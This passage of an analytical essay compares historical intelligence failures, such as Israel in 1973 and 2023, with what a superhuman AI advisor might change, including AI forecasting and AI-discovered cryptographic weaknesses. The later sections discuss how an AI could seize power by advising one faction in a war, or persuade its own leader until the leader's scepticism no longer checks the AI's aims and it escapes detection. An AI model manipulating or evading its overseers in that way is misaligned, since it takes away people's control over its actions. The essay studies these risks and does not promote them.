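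The official inquiry, led by the judge Shimon Agranat, put much of the blame on the concept and recommended dismissing Zeira and the chief of staff. That supports Jervis, because Zeira's analysts had most of the evidence and fitted it to their belief. Handel's paradox also applies, because Egypt was the weaker side and the Israelis expected it to avoid a war it would lose. But the last few hours before the war fit Dahl better, because Meir, who had not mobilised after Hussein's general warning, did so within hours of a precise one from a trusted agent.

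### Israel in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, about 4,000 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border at some thirty places. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had already obtained their plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence found an outline in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022.

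Most senior officers thought Hamas's plan was a guide for building up its forces, not something it would soon carry out. In Southern Command's worst case, several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. In November 2022, the command devoted one page of a roughly sixty-page document to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

Two or three junior intelligence officers disagreed. One of them, a sergeant known as V., had noticed that Hamas was practising parts of the plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email V. sent shortly before the attack, saying it was "no longer a plan only on paper", and a lieutenant colonel's response to V.'s warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Hanauer and Connell mainly blame political and military leaders, who had also moved intelligence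 resources away from Gaza to other threats.

A panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The panel found no shortage of information and concluded, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert".

But in Keegan's terms, delivery failed as well as acceptance, because some of the people who could have acted never received the plan. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of it after the attack. The head of operations, Shlomi Binder, was not briefed on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Some officers who saw the plan did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it.

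In the hours before the attack, agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, learned that Hamas had activated a number of SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they dismissed this because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before. But Ynetnews reports that Hamas had planned to invade during the autumn holidays of 2022 and then postponed the attack. If so, the earlier activation may have been part of preparations for a real attack, which the agents later remembered as a false alarm. The timing is uncertain, because another Ynetnews account puts the postponed attacks in the spring.

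At 4.30 a.m. the Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies, and a team went south to stop a possible infiltration, but it was far too small. As *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* points out, leaders who decide to act on a warning may still take the wrong action. General Short did this in Hawaii in 1941 when he prepared mainly against sabotage.

Handel's explanation fits the 2023 Hamas attack especially well. As Wirtz explains, Israeli officers mostly accepted that Hamas was planning and training, but they judged the plan by how it would fare against an alert army. On the morning of the attack, the border units were at half strength because of a holiday.

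Jervis's explanation also fits. The military had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to a summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Hamas encouraged this assumption by discussing its supposed wish for calm on lines it knew Israel was tapping, while couriers carried the real orders. Halevi said in November 2026 that Hamas had invested heavily in creating this impression, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*.

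Betts's pessimism about remedies looks justified too. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. In September 2023, "red teams" re-examined the belief that Hamas wanted a long-term arrangement and largely agreed with it. Even so, the military's own investigation found no meaningful attempt over the years to question its assumptions, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that the Agranat Commission had also found that Israel underestimated its enemy, missed warnings and had unprepared forces.

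The case is harder for Dahl to explain. Few defenders have had such a precise account of how an enemy would attack, but it did not include the date of the attack. To act on it, Israel would have had to keep more troops on the Gaza border for about seventeen months, leaving fewer for other fronts. A few extra companies would probably still have been worthwhile.

These findings come mostly from the military's investigations of itself. Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, refused to set up a state commission like Agranat's, and another military panel, under the retired general Roni Numa, could examine officers but not politicians. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Numa blames reliance on technology. An unofficial civilian inquiry held the government responsible, according to Ynetnews' *Civilian inquiry blames Netanyahu, government for October 7 failures*. Hindsight is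 also a problem, because V. is well known for having been right. To judge the lieutenant colonel fairly, we would need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms.

### What made leaders listen

The table compares these cases with earlier ones by whether the leader had reason to trust the source, could check the claim, and had some action ready to take.

| Who had to decide | Reason to trust the source | Way to check | Action ready | Accepted? |
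|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, 1941 | Weak: many predicted dates had passed | Little | None he thought safe | No |
| Nimitz before Midway, 1942 | Strong: decrypts had already guided him to the Coral Sea | Several decrypts and the water trick | Move three carriers | Yes |
| Admiralty on convoy size, 1942 | Fairly strong: Blackett's group had done well | The Navy's own records | Combine convoys | Yes |
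| Kennedy's advisers, September 1962 | Weak: few shared McCone's views | Flights they had restricted | More flights | Late |
| Kennedy, October 1962 | Strong | Photographs and missile data | Blockade or air strike | Yes |
| Meir, morning of 6 October 1973 | Strong: a well-placed agent | Little time | Mobilise | Yes, too late |
| France and Germany, 2021 | Weaker after Iraq | Visible troops but hidden sources | Prepare sanctions | Partly |
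| Israeli commanders, 2023 | Weak: junior analysts | Hamas's exercises | No plan for a large attack | No |

Leaders seem to have accepted accurate intelligence more readily when they could check it than when they only had a good source. Admiral Theobald had reports from the same codebreakers as Nimitz but decided they were a ruse. Kennedy's advisers argued for weeks about McCone's suspicion that the Soviets were placing missiles in Cuba, but accepted the photographs within a day. Kurchatov could similarly test stolen bomb designs by calculation, whereas Stalin could not test a report about what Hitler intended.

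A prepared response probably helps leaders act on intelligence because it gives them something to decide. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that officials receive careful statements of probability with no prepared response and nobody clearly responsible for preparing one. Jake Sullivan avoided part of this problem in 2021 by asking doubtful allies to plan for a Russian invasion of Ukraine even if they didn't believe it would happen.

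Dismissing a threat can also leave leaders without a plan for it. Israel had no plan for a large attack from Gaza because its commanders thought such an attack was impossible. The comparison covers only a few cases, all of them famous, so it cannot show which condition matters most.

### Trusting the wrong adviser

Leaders who reject a good warning have often accepted bad advice from someone else. In 1973 Golda Meir relied on Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence. In 2023 the Gaza Division's intelligence officer firmly rejected the idea that Hamas would carry out its attack plan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Churchill's personal trust in Lindemann made him more willing to accept Lindemann's advice, which was right about the atomic bomb but wrong about bombing houses.

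Leaders can also accept a false alarm. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British analysts expected to find weapons of mass destruction, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Jervis's explanation covers both this mistake and the failure to expect an attack. Telling leaders to take warnings more seriously would therefore prevent some disasters but cause others.

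An adviser's good record can mislead a leader. In the earlier example, an adviser who always predicted peace would be right in 995 months out of 1,000 and would miss every attack. Zeira's success in the spring of 1973 was therefore weak evidence that he could recognise a coming war. A leader needs to know how an adviser did when the danger was real, and there are seldom enough such occasions to judge.

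### Warnings that leave no trace

Air University Press's review of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* repeats an old saying among intelligence officers that every event is either "an operational success or an intelligence failure". Historians have a similar bias. *Early Warning Revisited*, an Israeli military paper, notes that for decades scholars of surprise focused on cases where warning had failed.

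Suppose leaders heed 80 of 100 good warnings, and the enemy calls off those 80 attacks but carries out the other 20. Someone who studied only the 20 attacks would wrongly conclude that leaders always ignore good warnings. Dahl's comparison of failures with successes reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because some successes are harder to find than others. An enemy who cancels an invasion may leave no public record, whereas a foiled bomb plot may lead to arrests and a trial.

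When an expected attack does not come, officials judging the next warning may not know whether the last one was wrong. If Israel's precautions in the spring of 1973 had deterred an attack, they would have looked just as unnecessary afterwards. Hamas came close to carrying out its attack plan on at least two holidays before October 2023, but Israeli intelligence learned this only during the war that followed. Until then, the quiet on those holidays had looked like evidence that Hamas did not want to fight.

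## What the cases imply about a superhuman advisor

Several writers use this history to predict what AI will do for political and military leaders, and two of their predictions may both be right. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, thinks governments with AI will still suffer surprise attacks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks an AI could gain power by advising one side in a war.

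### Surprise and power

Brenner's first reason is missing data. A government may have far more information than it can use and still lack the fact it needs, especially about a country as closed as North Korea. Laws and secrecy rules keep some data separate, and opponents plant false information, which AI makes easier to produce. His second reason is leaders' closed minds. Besides Israel in 1973, he cites President Trump, who was sure that Iran's government would fall before it could block the Strait of Hormuz.

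His third reason is that rivals, unlike the weather, react to preparations. A government that prepares for an attack may lead the enemy to change its plan. The enemy will have AI too. Brenner expects competing AI systems to disagree even within one government, and he thinks surprise would become more likely if they all agreed.

Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts. He claims only that it will not end surprise. He could be right even if an advisor prevented nine surprises out of ten, which would help a leader a great deal.

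Kokotajlo made his argument around 2019 in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another reader had pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as "strategic advisor" to one of them, and the AI would somehow be in charge when the war ended.

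Keegan argues that information achieves little without force, but here the faction would supply the force. Kokotajlo's argument still requires that the advice make the faction win and that the advisor then gain control of the faction. The Spanish conquests are weak evidence for either, because the Spaniards also had steel weapons, horses and resistance to the diseases they brought, and they commanded in person.

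In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that AI would be better suited to war than to production. He thought that if a company grew rich through AI, governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. He made an exception for a sudden jump in AI's abilities that caught the world unprepared. Speed matters because information seems to count for more when the losing side has no time to recover, as the Falklands War suggests.

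Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the wider dispute in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Some analysts fear that the first state with a superhuman AI could find and destroy its rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon replies that the rival could take countermeasures that even such an AI would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to keep any lead short. Rendall and colleagues add that this fear could make states quicker to attack in a crisis, even if it were unjustified.

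### Whether deeper planning pays

A superhuman advisor might see further ahead than any human strategist. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, measures planning by the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably judge. Some moves are traps, which look attractive unless the planner sees far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the sixth decision, a side that can see five decisions ahead may fall into it, while a side that can see six will not. A small difference in ability can therefore have a large effect.

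Traps can be worth setting even if they seldom work. If a trap gains 100 when the enemy falls for it and loses 10 when he does not, it comes out ahead on average as long as it works more than one time in eleven.

Chess shows that deeper planning can beat human experience. A reader in KatjaGrace's discussion described a match in which a grandmaster, helped by an older chess program, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer program. But chess players see the whole board, start with equal forces and cannot change the rules.

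Brenner doubts that long-range planning can work as well outside such games. He borrows an argument from weather forecasting, where small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose an error doubles every month. If it starts at a thousandth of the size that would ruin a plan, the plan stays usable for about ten months, since ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. An advisor with information a thousand times more exact could plan only about ten months further ahead.

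This limits long forecasts more than planning, because an advisor can revise a plan whenever something unexpected happens. The historical cases also favour short plans with good information. Yamamoto's elaborate plan for Midway depended on the Americans reacting as he expected, whereas Nimitz mainly needed to know where four Japanese carriers would be on one morning. Repeatedly seeing a few moves further than its rival would probably help an advisor more than one brilliant plan covering many years.

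### The five stages with an advisor

Keegan's five stages help show which limits better cognitive ability could remove. The table assumes an advisor that only answers questions.

| Stage | What the advisor could improve | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Breaking ciphers and finding patterns in material already collected | Facts nobody has recorded, and planted falsehoods |
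| Delivery | Decoding, translating and sorting almost at once | Secrecy rules, and questions nobody asks |
| Acceptance | Giving answers the leader can check | Answers about intentions, which are hard to check |
| Interpretation | Combining all the evidence and keeping unlikely dangers in view | Evidence that fits two explanations equally well |
| Implementation | Using existing forces better | Too few forces, and the time needed to build more |

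Some of the facts the United States lacked before Pearl Harbor were in thousands of Japanese messages that the Navy had recorded but could not read. An advisor good enough at codebreaking might have decrypted the order about torpedoes within days. But no advisor could have looked up how hard Ukrainians would fight in 2022, because nobody knew.

Plans that exist only in a few people's heads are harder to discover. Pruet and colleagues think AI may become good enough at predicting behaviour to roughly reconstruct a cabinet's private discussion without a spy. The result would still be an estimate, and it could go out of date. Israel's "concept" was a fairly good account of Egyptian thinking until Sadat changed his mind.

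Opponents will also try to mislead the advisor. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, expects AI to help dishonest agents invent plausible reports and forge documents to support them. He concludes that human sources with a long, tested record will become more valuable. AI may help to test them, and he cites a system that told liars from truthful people with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory. Even if it were as accurate in the field, screening 1,000 agents of whom 20 were lying would lead it to accuse about 20 honest agents as well as nearly all the liars.

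A superhuman advisor would mostly eliminate delays in delivering intelligence. At Gazala the British were reading Rommel's messages a week late, and in Washington the Army translated Tokyo's question about torpedo nets three weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Secrecy rules would remain, and some of them can keep an attack plan from the officers who need it.

An advisor that only answers questions also depends on someone asking the right ones. The Admiralty had not asked Blackett about the size of convoys. A leader could reduce this problem by regularly asking what he had overlooked, but he would still have to take the answer seriously.

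A leader could learn to trust a superhuman advisor more easily than a human one, because it could answer thousands of questions whose answers the leader could check. But a good record on where ships are is little evidence that the advisor can predict whether an enemy will attack. The leader would also have to consider whether an opponent had tampered with it. Moscow suspected the Cambridge spies partly because their reports were so good, and a superhuman advisor would give a suspicious leader the same reason for doubt.

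The advisor would probably help most with interpretation. It could read every report, add up weak pieces of evidence instead of dismissing them one at a time, and recommend an alert even when a disaster was unlikely. It could not tell blackmail from invasion if the evidence fitted both equally well, but it could suggest what else to look for, such as the blood supplies that Russia moved to the border in 2022.

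The advisor could also start from a wrong assumption. The strategist Kenneth Payne, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that an AI programmed to expect rational behaviour might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that the officials avoided. People make such mistakes too, as they did in the September 1962 estimate.

The means to act would remain the firmest limit on what a superhuman advisor could achieve in a short war. By Lanchester's square law, a side with a tenth of its enemy's strength would have to split the enemy into more than a hundred parts and fight each separately to win, and no advisor could arrange that very often.

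Improving only some of the stages therefore has a limited effect. If each of the five stages goes right four times in five, about a third of good reports lead to useful action. An advisor that made delivery and interpretation perfect would raise this to about half, or to 64 per cent if leaders also always accepted its good advice. Raising it further would require better sources or more means to act.

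### AI forecasting and military planning in 2026

Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts. The two studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Expert-level accuracy is not superhuman, but an AI system can make thousands of forecasts at little cost, and a government could update them all every day.

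A forecaster's average accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting surprise attacks. Forecasting tests often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose an enemy attacks in 5 months out of 1,000. A forecaster who says 0.5 per cent every month gets a Brier score of about 0.005 (lower is better) and never gives a useful warning. Another says 50 per cent in ten months, including all five with attacks, and zero in the rest, and scores 0.0025. The second forecaster would be far more useful to a government, but their scores differ by only a hundredth of the score for always guessing 50 per cent. That difference could easily go undetected in a test that mixed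 such questions with hundreds about elections and prices.

The public evidence on military planning is thinner. Brenner writes that AI has transformed targeting and battlefield tactics, manages supply chains well, and can help decide where to place limited defences. These tasks are closer to Blackett's kind of work than to advice on whether to start a war. Brenner's Iranian example suggests that a government can have good targeting tools and still misjudge its enemy, though he does not say what any AI system advised.

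For the OpenAI study, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and experts. Many thought the deciding factor would be whether armed forces could absorb AI into their work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that could not do this to a dinner guest whose jaw "is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues also wrote that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. That is a notable admission from a company that sells AI, but models have improved considerably since February.

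### Inventions

Many of the limits in the historical cases arose because the advantage depended on knowing an enemy's secret. That knowledge may lose its value when the enemy changes a plan or a cipher, and using it may reveal the source. Inventions are more durable. British radar, for example, kept detecting German bombers after the Germans knew it existed.

An invention usually takes time to build and test, though. If a project needs D years of thinking and B years of building, and an advisor makes the thinking k times faster, the total time is:

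T = D/k + B

If a ten-year project is half thinking and half building, thinking ten times faster would shorten it to five and a half years, and even instant thinking would still leave five. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum was a few pages long, but the Americans then had to build enormous plants. Rendall and colleagues report that AI sceptics raise the same objection, that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

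Pruet and colleagues describe what could happen if AI made progress in detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. The next ten years would bring a century's worth of progress. The United States expects its new missile submarines to stay hidden for decades, but they might become easy to find before the last of the class was first deployed. This example assumes that AI would speed up building and testing as much as thinking, which is the point in dispute.

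An advisor could also look for inventions that need little building. Resetting the depth charges required a new fuse and some persuasion, and it helped aircraft sink several times as many U-boats. Mathematics needs even less building, so a superhuman advisor may have its earliest effect in codebreaking.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither attack affected systems in use.

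Later discoveries did. On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use", but said the threat was not "immediate and widespread". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

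On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unofficial clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted replaced that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves had been "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

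The best attack previously known to the public on such a curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack a million times faster, but that attack would still take about ten million years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. So Schneier's source could be right even if no one can read a message.

Still, the findings are the best evidence so far that AI can produce the kind of advantage that Bletchley Park had. They also suggest that such an advantage could extend to messages encrypted in the past. The NSA advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. New ciphers cannot protect those copies, just as new Soviet codes could not protect the telegrams that the Americans read in Venona.

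Keeping such an advantage would be difficult, since two companies had found weaknesses separately. An older example, from Pruet and colleagues' study, is GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret for years until outsiders published the idea. Anyone able enough can discover the same mathematical facts. Even an official warning can help a rival, because it reveals that there is something to find. Valsorda's reasoning resembles that of the Soviet physicist Flerov, who guessed from missing journal articles that the Americans were working on a bomb.

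The American government now seems to want more control over what others learn. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The rules could require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in continuing their research, but the separate discoveries support their argument.

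The response also shows that acting on good information can take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to replace their own cryptography. They have aggressively accelerated the work but still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that the timing was fortunate for defenders because the move to new methods was already under way.

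Some of these discoveries are easier to check than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. Checking a subtler improvement may take experts even if a computer has checked the proof, because someone has to make sure that the theorem matches the claim. In December the public could check nothing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and Bitcoin plunged.

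### Persuasion

A persuasive advisor could help a leader obtain resources that other people control. Mark Oliphant's talks with American physicists in 1941, for example, helped the atomic bomb project obtain factories that Britain could not spare. Brenner writes that AI can already change people's political views and expects a more general AI to be "wonderfully persuasive". Mulligan suggests that intelligence officers use AI to get better at persuading the people they want to recruit.

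Persuasiveness may help less with an opponent, who can distrust an argument because of who is making it. Churchill's warning to Stalin was true, but Stalin knew how much Britain would gain if he believed it. A government that knew its rival had a superhuman advisor could distrust all of the rival's proposals, or refuse to negotiate.

The advisor's own leader is an easier target for persuasion. Lindemann's influence over Churchill helped the atomic bomb project, but it also gave weight to a badly mistaken estimate of what bombing could do. If an advisor became so persuasive that its leader accepted everything it said, the leader's scepticism would no longer protect against the advisor's mistakes or any aims the advisor had of its own.

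Kokotajlo's argument depends on such aims. Kim Philby is the closest of the historical cases to an adviser working for someone else. He betrayed many agents to Moscow from inside MI6 but did not gain control of the British government. He had to hide from colleagues who were about as clever as he was, and intercepted Soviet messages eventually led to his dismissal. An AI far more able than the people checking it might be harder to catch, especially if they depended on it to interpret the evidence.

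### Weaknesses of the comparison

The human advantages in these cases were narrow. Bletchley could read Rommel's orders but could not give the British more tanks, and Blackett could improve a convoy without knowing where the U-boats were. Britain had good codebreakers, good scientific advisers and scientists with the idea for an atomic bomb, but they worked in separate groups that often could not share their secrets. A single superhuman advisor could combine all three kinds of help. For example, it might read an enemy's plan, work out the best response and design a cheap weapon for it. These cases may therefore understate what such an advisor could do.

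Most of the advantages were also temporary, often because the opponent changed a cipher. A superhuman advisor might break each new cipher in hours, so changing it would no longer help. But the opponent might also have an advisor and use it to design better ciphers and look for signs that someone was reading its messages. Two equally good advisors might cancel out much of each other's effect, as British and German codebreakers partly did in the Atlantic.

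The effect of a very large lead in ability is the hardest thing to judge from history. Stalin, Nimitz and Kennedy all had human advisors and human opponents. If an AI were only somewhat better than the best human staff, these cases should be a fair guide. If it were far better in every field, its user might find options that nobody in these cases thought of, and we cannot tell from the record how many such options exist.
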